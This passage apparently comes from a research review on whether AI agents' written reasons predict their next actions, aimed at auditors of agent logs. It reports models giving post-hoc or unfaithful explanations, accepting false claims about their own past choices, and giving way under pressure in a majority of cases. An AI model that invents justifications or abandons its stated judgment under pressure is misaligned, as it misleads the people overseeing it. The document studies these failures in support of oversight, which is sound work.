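| Study | Measure | Reasoning before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, StrategyQA, GPT-4 | Share of implied answers that were right | 81.1% | 83.9% |
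| Hong and Roth, StrategyQA, stronger of two judges | Gain in accuracy | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |
| Hong and Roth, text passages, Llama-3-8B | Gain in exact matches | 24.0 points | 3.2 points |

The large gain in the last row probably has little to do with the reasoning coming first. In one case, the predictor had to forecast the model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, it guessed a date. With the reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly forecast that the model would decline to answer. The predictor also had the passage, so the reasoning gave it a detail it could have found there itself.

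When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, which supports this interpretation. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that helped predict any model's answers. The short explanations written after the answer mostly left out this information.

Longer reasoning can also be less helpful for predicting choices. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues compared the explanation in the model's reply with its full chain of thought. The explanation gave a higher NSG, although it averaged 135 words and the chain of thought averaged 722. They suggest that the explanation names the important features, which are harder to pick out in the chain of thought. Together, these results give an auditor no reason to discard a justification just because the agent wrote it after acting.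 Its content seems to matter more, as does how much of that content is already obvious from the log.

### People gained less than models did

Explanations helped people little, if at all, in the StrategyQA study, though its other gains look impressive. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to 350 altered questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

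| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a variant | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a variant | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a variant | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added a fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantifier | 82% | 84% |

The volunteers' notes help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. After reading that schools offer free lunches only to eligible students, one volunteer could work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed, volunteers had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct first guess. One volunteer read that mail carriers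 have a less dangerous job than some others, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

The model judges may have gained so much more than the volunteers partly because the judges could decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker judge was only 40.5% accurate without explanations, which is worse than chance. If a refusal counted as an error, explanations could have raised accuracy just by making the judges more willing to answer. The judges also agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so an auditor who plans to have people read the log shouldn't expect the gains that researchers measured with models.

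### Training models to predict themselves

If untrained explanations remove at most about a third of the errors, developers might train models to write better ones. But nobody can look up the true cause of a model's choice, so it is hard to know what a good explanation would be. Most researchers have got around this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and checking whether the model's answer changes when they remove it. They can then train the model to mention the hint only when it affected the answer.

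Success with hints may not carry over to many other cases. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points with hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has a second model flag unexpected behavior. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects responses to each version to see which edits change the behavior. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code defined a random-number function with two parameters named "max" and "min." The function adds the second parameter to a random amount smaller than the first, so with inputs of 10 and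 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma put the upper limit at 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b," the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

Each experiment provides a question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the parameters would change Gemma's description. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to answer such questions about their own behavior. Both models improved on new cases from the same source, on conversations from a different source, and on planted hints, which were not part of the training. This generalization was broader than earlier work had reported.

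But Claude Opus 4.8, without that training, did about as well as the trained models when it read the same transcripts. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did, and Llama predicted Qwen's as well as Qwen did. The researchers found no evidence that the models had privileged access to information about themselves.

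This result seems to conflict with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, but a difference in what the outsiders knew may explain it. In the earlier study, the outsider knew nothing about the model except its answer to one question, while in the later study it had trained on many examples of the model's behavior. If that is the reason, self-knowledge may add little for an auditor who already has a long log. However, the studies also used different tasks and models, which could explain the difference instead.

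A model that answers yes or no about a proposed change is also less useful than one that volunteers the cause. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations from the same investigations, with mixed results. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger Qwen model became better at recognizing whether a hint had been responsible, improving from 59% to 68% accuracy. The smaller one didn't improve. On other behavior, the trained explanations helped weak readers predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. A developer who tested them only on a weak reader could conclude that the training had worked.

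*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses CHIVE on a newer Qwen model to produce 4,520 training questions about how often a behavior occurs. The correct answer is 0% for 1,608 of them, so always answering 0% would be exactly right more than a third of the time. A trained model's score on such questions means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

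Another potential problem with training a model to explain its choices is that the training may change its behavior. The correct answers come from the model's behavior before training, so it could learn to describe how it used to behave.

In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that a model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without part of the prompt, such as a hint or a description of the user's role. They also penalized it for drifting from its original behavior, though it still drifted somewhat. In cases where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, and the model's explanation matched one of them, it usually matched the new behavior: 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations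 fitted the old behavior better.

The explanations also covered behavior the model had learned in other training. The researchers taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without any explanations, and it was right 90.5% of the time about how removing a hint would affect those answers.

This would be valuable to an auditor, because developers often update the model inside an agent, and old explanations could otherwise become misleading. But when Guo and colleagues randomly corrupted the training answers, the effect appeared only if at least about 70% of the answers agreed with the model's current behavior. The 70% figure isn't a general rule, because answers from a Llama model worked even though they agreed with Qwen's original behavior only 53% of the time. Even then, the share of correct explanations fell from 88% to 69%.

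The larger limitation is that the question named the part of the prompt to remove, so the model never had to find the cause itself. It filled in a fixed sentence about the result. An agent explaining why it deleted a file would have to pick the cause out of everything in its input. Each model was also trained and tested on only one type of task.

### From a related question to an agent's next step

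These results apply best to agents that repeatedly make the same kind of decision. Suppose an agent that handles refund requests approves $40 for a long-standing customer and writes that it approves anything under $50. The next request is for $45, from a new customer. This is almost exactly the test that Mayne and colleagues ran, since the two cases differ in two features and the agent's first decision doesn't affect the second request. An auditor who reads the explanation would expect approval, but one who sees only the decision couldn't tell whether the agent approved the first refund because of the customer's loyalty.

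The gain is probably smaller for most agent logs. An experimenter chooses counterfactuals close to the original question, whereas an agent's next step may be a different kind of decision. After opening a file, a coding agent may edit it, search for another one or run a test, and its reason for opening the file may not bear on that choice. Even among medical and financial records, NSG fell steadily when Mayne and colleagues let the records differ in up to three or five features.

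The auditor may also have more evidence than the observer in these experiments, who knew only one of the model's earlier answers. An agent log may hold hundreds of decisions. After 200 refund requests, the auditor could see from the decisions alone that approvals stop at $50. Even a single decision can reveal a simple habit, as Mayne and colleagues found with Qwen 3 0.6B, which gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset. Seeing one answer and its explanation improved a predictor's accuracy more for this model than for any other Qwen 3 model, compared with seeing no answers. But the explanation added little once the predictor had seen the answer.

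Explanations would also help less as the auditor sees more of the agent's history. Some of the benefit in that study came from correcting readers who expected the model to change its answer when it didn't. An auditor who has watched an agent behave the same way for fifty steps is unlikely to make that mistake often. The auditor is more likely to miss the step at which the agent does something new, and the average gain on single questions doesn't show whether explanations help with that.

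An agent's steps also depend on one another. The models in these experiments answered each counterfactual afresh, so explaining one choice could not affect the next. An agent may reread its explanation and follow it, which would make the explanation more predictive than these results suggest. Its actions also change what it sees next, so an auditor forecasting several steps ahead has to predict the results of commands or the replies of other people, which an accurate account of how the agent decides won't provide.

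Most of these studies also used questions with two possible answers, whereas an agent's next step may be a command, a message or a page of code. If a model explains that it includes the names of people and places in its summaries, a reader still can't predict the wording of the next summary, because many different summaries would fit. Chen and colleagues saw this problem early on and suggested having the reader pick the real output from a set that includes fakes. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions, and found the explanations less helpful for the medical suggestions. CHIVE avoids the problem by reducing each response to a yes-or-no question about one behavior. An auditor could likewise forecast whether the agent's next command will delete anything, rather than the exact command.

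A researcher could fairly easily measure how quickly the gain shrinks as the history grows. They could repeat the experiment but show the predictor 1, 10 or 100 of the model's earlier decisions before each forecast, with and without the explanations. If NSG stayed near 30% after 100 decisions, that would be good evidence that explanations contain information an auditor can't easily get from a log of actions. If it fell close to zero, explanations would mainly be useful for new agents and unfamiliar situations.

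## Testing whether the stated reason governed the action

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if it is false. Its truth matters more when an auditor wants to predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation, because the reason that governed one action may also govern the next. For example, the refund agent's $50 limit is a good guide to how it will handle a new customer's request only if the agent approved the first refund because of the limit rather than the customer's loyalty.

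Researchers have tested stated reasons in three main ways. In a consistency test, they check whether the action follows from what the agent wrote. In a repair test, they change the fact that the agent gave as its reason and have it choose again. In a substitution test, they give the agent reasoning written for a different situation and see whether its action changes. An auditor can test consistency from the log alone but must rerun the agent for the other two tests.

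### Checking the action against the reasoning

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested consistency in Texas Hold'em, using a betting rule based on two numbers. Equity is roughly a hand's chance of winning. Pot odds are the price of staying in, divided by what the pot would hold once the player had paid it. A player who must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. Before acting, the agents had to write down both numbers, their decision, and this rule:

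- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise call, which means paying just enough to stay in.

In one hand, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. Haiku instead decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength." Its action matched that decision, but the decision contradicted the rule it had just written. Wang therefore measured separately whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning and whether the action followed from the conclusion.

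The step from conclusion to action turned out to be very reliable, but only when the conclusion was easy to find.

| Model | Mismatch when a program searched the free text | Mismatch when the agent labeled its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too little text to measure | 1.4% |

The search program looked for phrases such as "should raise" and used the last one it found. Agents often mention an option they go on to reject, so the program frequently picked the wrong one. An auditor who relied on it would have concluded that about a quarter of the agents' decisions contradicted their reasoning. Asking agents to put their decision on a labeled line avoids most of this error. But the auditor gets no lead time, since the line only names the action that follows immediately.

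The step from reasoning to conclusion is more useful for forecasting, because a rule can apply to hands the agent hasn't played yet. In 62.1% of 1,928 decisions, Haiku chose the action that its stated rule gives for the true equity, as estimated by simulation. An auditor who could see Haiku's cards and forecast every move from that rule would have been right about that often. Wang didn't compare this with forecasts based on past moves.

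Wang could classify 653 of the decisions that departed from the rule. In 38%, Haiku's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15. Another 29% were close calls. In the remaining 218 (33%), Haiku had reasonable numbers and the right rule but drew the wrong conclusion. All but one of these mistakes were too cautious.

A forecaster could correct for such a bias. Suppose the rule requires a raise in 60% of decisions. The 218 mistakes make up 11% of all decisions, so Haiku would fail to raise in about 19% of those that require it. The forecaster would then give calling, checking or folding a combined probability of about 19% when the rule requires a raise, and would make no correction when it requires a call or a fold. The forecaster would still need to allow separately for errors in the equity estimate.

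The 99.5% is weaker evidence of a cautious disposition than it seems. When staying in is free, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. No action is more aggressive than a raise, so even random mistakes in those hands would count as cautious. However, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the hand, cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. This drop suggests that some of the caution was real. It also means that a small change to an agent's instructions could make the forecaster's correction too large. The correction doesn't apply to other models either, since DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of decisions.

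An agent can pass a consistency test even if its stated reasoning didn't cause its action. If it is already inclined to fold, it can write down a low equity estimate that makes folding look correct. Four-fifths of DeepSeek's larger errors in estimating equity were underestimates, and an auditor can't tell from the text whether those estimates led to cautious play or justified it. Including a rule in the agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang put the betting rule in the prompt without asking for written work, the three models followed it in only 49% to 60% of decisions.

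### Supplying the fact the agent said was missing

When an agent says it rejected an option because the option lacked something, an auditor can add what was missing and ask again, as Rastogi did in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026). This test resembles the counterfactual questions that observers used to predict models' answers, except that the auditor bases the change on the model's stated reason.

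In one case, a small Llama model was given short profiles of six films and asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence from another film's profile and added it to this one, so that it said the director died in 2010. This was false, but the model's only stated reason for ruling out the film was that the information was missing. Rastogi then asked the question again in a new prompt that left out the model's earlier answer.

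A switch after this edit could simply mean that any new sentence attracts the model's attention. Rastogi therefore compared four edits, which had these results in the film example:

| Added sentence | Added to the rejected option | Added to an option the model hadn't mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| States the missing fact | Model switched to the edited option | Model kept its choice |
| Irrelevant, of similar length | Model kept its choice | Model kept its choice |

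Rastogi also repeated each question without any edit. The models always gave the same answer again, so chance variation can't explain the switches.

The main result comes from three open models choosing among four options. Rastogi counted the questions on which only one of the two sentences led the model to choose the rejected option. The missing fact did so on 25 questions and the irrelevant sentence on 7, an odds ratio of 3.57. The absolute difference was small. Across about 380 questions, the missing fact caused 18 more switches than the irrelevant sentence, a difference of just under 5 percentage points.

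| Comparison | Models and options | Switches with only one of the two edits | Odds ratio | Significant after correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact vs. irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | Original three, four options | 25 vs. 7 | 3.57 | Yes |
| Missing fact vs. irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | Three others, four options | 10 vs. 6 | 1.67 | No |
| Missing fact vs. irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | Original three, six options | 32 vs. 15 | 2.13 | No |
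| Missing fact vs. irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | Original three, four options | 17 vs. 6 | 2.83 | No |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected vs. the unmentioned option | Original three, six options | 36 vs. 9 | 4.00 | Yes |

The effect of the missing fact did not replicate with other models or with more options, although the differences were in the same direction and the tests may have been too small to detect an effect. Rastogi's strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason: with six options, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected option was much more likely to cause a switch than adding it to an option the model hadn't mentioned.

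One explanation is that the rejected option was the model's second choice. Before any edit, the models gave it about twice the probability of the unmentioned option, so a smaller shift could have been enough to make them choose it. Rastogi couldn't confirm this, because almost all the suitable cases came from one model. If the explanation is right, a rejection can help a forecaster identify the option the agent is most likely to switch to, even when the stated reason is wrong.

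A repair test can also go wrong in several ways. The sentences with the missing facts read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, and among the pairs closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. A new date can change which answer is correct, and the model should then switch whatever its original reason was. Answers were misread here too. Rastogi's first program recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the checkable responses, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

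Even a clean repair test doesn't show what caused the original choice. The second answer is a new decision, and the model may give a fitting reason for whatever it chooses, much as people in choice blindness experiments defend choices they never made. But an auditor can rule out some reasons without rerunning the model, by checking them against the profile. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

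### Giving the agent reasoning from another decision

Substituting different reasoning tests whether an action depends on the reasoning just before it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as an agent in a grid of rooms and walls. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal by moving left, right, up or down. The researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had moved in a different direction. They then made the model answer immediately.

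The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. With 90% of the transplanted reasoning in place, its top choice was the transplanted move in 68.9% of cases. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice only 5.8% of the time.

A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers inserted a remark into the model's reasoning saying that, on a second look at the grid, its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was 0.95 or more. Inserting a neutral sentence instead changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

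These results show that the text can control the action, but not that the reasons in it do. The added sentence contained no reason except a claim to have looked again, and the transplanted reasoning may have contained the name of a move or a description of a different grid. An agent that follows such text might still have chosen its original move without relying on the reasons it wrote.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran a more controlled substitution. Their agents, based on two small Qwen models, had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The first message listed which files were locked. Later, a background process switched some of the locks, each time reporting which file it had changed but not whether that file was now locked. The agent could always work this out. For example, a file that started locked and changed once was now unlocked.

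The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. They had the model write its reasoning for each history, then swapped the two texts. The first comparison used files whose locks had not changed since the start.

| File in the history | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B moved the file (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
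| Locked | Locked file | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked file | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked file | 45 | 41 |

When the history changed but the reasoning stayed the same, the agent's choice of whether to move the file changed in at most two pairs. The reasoning therefore almost completely determined the action, even though the prompt still contained the correct information.

The agents seemed to follow the plan in the reasoning more than the facts cited for it. When the researchers changed only the statements about whether the file was locked, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. In one edited text, the reasoning listed a file as unlocked but still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch it. A forecaster reading such a log should give more weight to the conclusion than to the facts cited for it.

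In a harder version, where the file's lock had changed once, the result held for only one of the two models. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs when given the wrong reasoning and in 4 when given its own. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 12 and 7 of 303 pairs, respectively. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent will follow its reasoning in one kind of decision because it does in another.

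### Whether earlier reasoning works as memory

Substitution tests usually concern reasoning that comes just before the action. An auditor forecasting the next step has only the reasoning from earlier steps, which can affect the agent's next action only if the software keeps it in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi tested the two kinds of reasoning separately by controlling whether the agent reasoned before each action and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt.

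| Qwen3-8B | Commands that broke the lock rule, 8 turns | Commands that broke the lock rule, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| New reasoning at each step, earlier reasoning removed | About 2% | 4.6% |
| New reasoning at each step, earlier reasoning kept | About 2% | 1.7% |

In the shorter task, nearly all of the benefit came from reasoning at the current step. Keeping the earlier reasoning began to help in the longer task. It also helped agents that acted without new reasoning, partly because they attempted fewer moves.

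Earlier notes became a problem when circumstances changed. In one experiment, the agent's last note correctly listed a file as unlocked, but a background process then locked it. When Qwen3-8B had its old notes but wrote no new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases, hardly fewer than the 36 when nothing had changed. When it wrote new reasoning, the number fell from 52 when nothing had changed to 21 when the file had been locked.

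The researchers combined these cases with others in which the process unlocked a file. They scored how much more often the agent acted in line with the change than it would have without it, from 0 (no response) to 1 (a complete response). With old notes and no new reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11. New reasoning raised the scores to 0.33 and 0.31.

How an auditor should forecast from an old rationale therefore depends on how the agent uses its notes. If the agent acts directly from them, the auditor should expect it to keep following them for a while after they become outdated. If it reasons again at every step, the auditor should update the facts in the rationale, then predict what the agent would conclude from them. The agent may still miss the change, as Qwen3-8B did in those 21 cases.

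### Beliefs that don't reach the action

An agent can describe its situation correctly and still not act on the description. Okcu and colleagues examined three moves in which their agent had walked into a wall. When they asked the model about the same grids, it correctly reported each time that the way was blocked. They chose these cases because the agent had failed, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is. The model also answered in a separate request, and may not have used that information when it moved.

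*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found a similar gap across many games. Three open models repeatedly chose between two actions, A and B, against an opponent that played each with a fixed probability. The prompt listed the payoffs and past moves. The researchers estimated each model's belief about the opponent in two ways, from its internal activations and by asking it directly. They worked out which action would give the higher payoff if the belief were correct.

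In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more than it did by choosing the best response to the beliefs that researchers read from its activations. The same pattern held for beliefs that the models stated in words. An auditor who read an accurate belief in the log and assumed that the agent would choose the best response to it would therefore often be wrong.

Part of the reason was a preference for the letter A. The model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its belief, but gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was the best response. The preference stayed with the letter when the researchers changed the labels, so an auditor could detect it from past actions and include it in the baseline. Adding the beliefs to the prompt changed the models' actions and reduced the imbalance between the two letters, but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

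The models in these games had to reply with a single letter, so the results may not apply to agents that reason first. The gap was also smaller in a newer model. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

Stated beliefs can improve a forecast even when they don't determine the action. Okcu and colleagues stopped their agent partway through its reasoning, at points where it favored a best move, and predicted whether it would come to favor a worse one within the next three sentences. Their baseline used the agent's progress through the reasoning, its current confidence, and how much its preferences had just shifted. Adding the agent's answers to questions about nearby walls, the key and the door raised the AUPRC, a score for ranking rare events, from 0.273 to 0.334, compared with 0.066 for random ranking. This is close to the comparison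 missing for agent logs, but it predicts a change within one decision, and the researchers had to ask the agent for its beliefs.

Reasoning about an opponent can influence the move more directly. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies, using the payoffs from the invented matches above. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured which strategy it attributed to the opponent and which move it favored. Changes in the attributed strategy tended to come before changes in the favored move.

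Against tit-for-tat, however, reasoning made the model's play worse. The probability it gave to the best move fell from 0.71 before reasoning to 0.35 afterward. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong strategy, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning. An auditor should therefore look for the belief the agent ended with, since a search for any mention of tit-for-tat would pick up many cases where the agent had abandoned that idea.

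As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and it rarely reconsidered. Writing that the opponent always defects would be a reasonable sign that the model would defect again, but a behavior-only baseline could often predict this from the run of defections.

### When the prompt settles the action first

An agent's next action may sometimes be predictable before it writes any reasoning. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated household tasks, science experiments and software tool calls. At several stages of training, they compared the action a model gave when it had to answer immediately with the one it gave after reasoning.

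Throughout training, the models chose better actions after reasoning than they did immediately. The immediate actions improved just as much, so the advantage of reasoning didn't grow, and the two kinds of action matched more often. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that supported a different action, later versions of the models were more likely than earlier ones to stick with the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. A substitution test run on an early version of an agent may therefore overstate how much a later version depends on its reasoning.

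Long prompts may be part of the explanation, because the instructions and history in an agent's prompt often narrow down its next action. When the models chose an action, nearly 80% of their attention went to the prompt, though this partly reflects the prompt's length and doesn't prove that the prompt decided the action. On mathematics and science questions with short prompts, agreement between the answers given immediately and those given after reasoning didn't increase much during training. Developers may be able to limit the effect. When Liu and colleagues left the final action out of the training signal for 30% of examples, the models no longer became more resistant to substituted reasoning.

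How early an action becomes settled depends on the task. In the grid world, the favored move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning (a median of 49%). In the prisoner's dilemma games that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied, the move settled near the end (a median of 98%). The studies used different models and may have defined "settled" differently, so the tasks may not account for all of the difference.

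An auditor who can rerun an agent could directly estimate how much the written reasoning affected its actions by making it answer without reasoning at a sample of steps. If the immediate action usually matches the logged one, the reasoning probably made little difference to the choice. The stated reasons could still be accurate, but the auditor might predict future choices just as well without them, by improving a forecast based on the situation and past actions.

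### What passing a test says about the next action

Suppose the refund agent follows its stated $50 limit in 95 of 100 logged requests. Passing this consistency test justifies using the limit to predict decisions on similar requests, with an error rate of about 5%. If all 100 requests came from long-standing customers, the result doesn't justify much confidence in predictions about new ones.

A repair test helps an auditor predict how the agent will respond when the fact it cited changes. If the agent refuses a refund, citing a missing receipt, then approves it when the auditor adds a receipt but not when the auditor adds an irrelevant document, the auditor can expect a receipt to matter in similar requests. The auditor should repeat the test on many requests, because Rastogi found only a small average effect. It also makes sense to vary other facts, such as the amount, because a receipt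 might change the decision on a $40 request but not on a $400 one.

After a successful substitution test, an auditor can reasonably predict an action from reasoning that the agent will have in front of it when it acts. If the agent rereads a plan to refuse every request until a manager replies, and changes its action when the auditor changes the plan, the plan is good evidence about its next few decisions. The auditor should also check what happens when the manager replies, because the agent may keep following an outdated plan. If the software deletes the plan and the agent reasons afresh each time, the auditor can conclude only that the next action will probably follow the next piece of reasoning, which the auditor hasn't seen.

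## Recognizing reasons made up after the choice, and why they may still predict

Rerunning an agent takes access and money, so an auditor would like to recognize a made-up reason just by reading it. Research on people suggests that this is hard, because people who invent a reason for a choice (confabulation) often sound exactly like people who give a real one. Language models invent reasons too, but an agent may reread an invented reason and act on it. The reason could then help predict the agent's next choice even though it doesn't explain the last one.

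### People who explain choices they never made

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson reported asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Knowing the effect of position would have helped someone forecast the next shopper's choice, but a reason about quality would not, because it applied equally to all four pairs.

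In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions, such as one that asked for the name of a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the share of related answers such as "Tide," from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever cited them as a reason for their answers, giving reasons such as "My mother uses Tide." When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. These reports had little to do with the real effect. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for one, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the pair had probably affected.

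Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in daily life. But the researchers' guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The participants may have been explaining themselves much as an outsider would. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that skeptics who cite the stocking study are wrong about what people should be able to introspect on. For example, a shopper could accurately report that one pair seemed smoother and be wrong only about why.

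In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Hall and coauthors (2010) later found the same effect with tastes and smells, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

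Raters who didn't know which choices were real found the reasons for swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. An auditor can therefore learn little from a rationale's tone. The content was more revealing, because some people cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had actually chosen a blond woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding.

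The second kind of reason contradicts the recorded choice but is better evidence of what the person preferred. Something similar could happen with agents whose software can override or resample their actions. If the log keeps a reason that contradicts the action, the auditor shouldn't assume the reason is wrong.

Giving reasons can also change what people choose later. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) give the example of someone who likes a Monet painting but, when asked why, can only think of things that are easy to put into words, such as a dull subject (a haystack) and some unpleasant colors. The person may then adopt the more negative attitude these reasons imply, at least temporarily. In their experiment, people who analyzed their reasons chose a different kind of poster to take home than people who didn't, and were less satisfied with it weeks later. Earlier experiments by Wilson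 and others found that people's stated attitudes matched their behavior less closely after they analyzed their reasons.

The timing of the next choice therefore matters to a forecaster. An invented reason may influence a choice that a person makes minutes later, but it may mislead the forecaster about a later choice, made once the reason no longer influences the person.

Many laboratories jointly repeated a related experiment and failed to reproduce its result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, the original 1983 experiment had college students write essays in favor of banning alcohol on campus. Those who felt they had a choice about writing changed their attitudes more than those who felt forced. Sleegers (2024) acknowledges in *When Replication Fails* that the failure concerns one experimental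 method and doesn't disprove the wider theory that people adjust their attitudes to fit their actions. The replication also didn't test what happens when people analyze their reasons.

### Telling a model that it made the opposite choice

Wu (2026) tried the same trick on people and language models in *Aligning to Illusions*. Both had to pick the better of two AI-written responses, as people do when producing training data for chatbots. In the human experiment, 50 participants noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. One participant picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then was shown the rejected answer in its place, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate."

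Wu then had 15 models choose between the responses in 200 pairs and explain each choice. A follow-up message asked the model to elaborate, in one of three ways:

- **Misattribution:** The message calmly stated that the model had preferred the response it had rejected.
- **Pressure:** The message named the right response but pressed the model to change its mind.
- **Control:** The message used the same wording as in the misattribution condition but named the right response. This shows how often simply asking again changes the choice.

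Nine models almost always corrected the false statement, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Models gave in much more often under pressure, with a median rate of 91.4% among the 13 models for which Wu could make a clean comparison.

The experiment was easier for the models than for the people, because each model's original choice and explanation were still in its input. A model could reject the false statement just by checking the transcript. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first preferred response B because that response tried to steer the discussion toward a solution. When Wu then told the model that it had chosen A, it praised A for staying "focused, clear, and relevant" and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent. This was the only such failure in 100 trials, but an auditor who had seen only the second explanation would have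 had no reason to doubt it.

Models were also more likely to accept the false statement when their original preference was weak. Choices based on weak preferences are the hardest to predict from past behavior, so they may be the ones an auditor most wants the agent to explain. The auditor should ask about the action exactly as the log records it, without suggesting that it was a mistake. If the agent has already faced objections, its explanation may reflect those objections more than the original choice.

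### Reasons that follow from a planted answer

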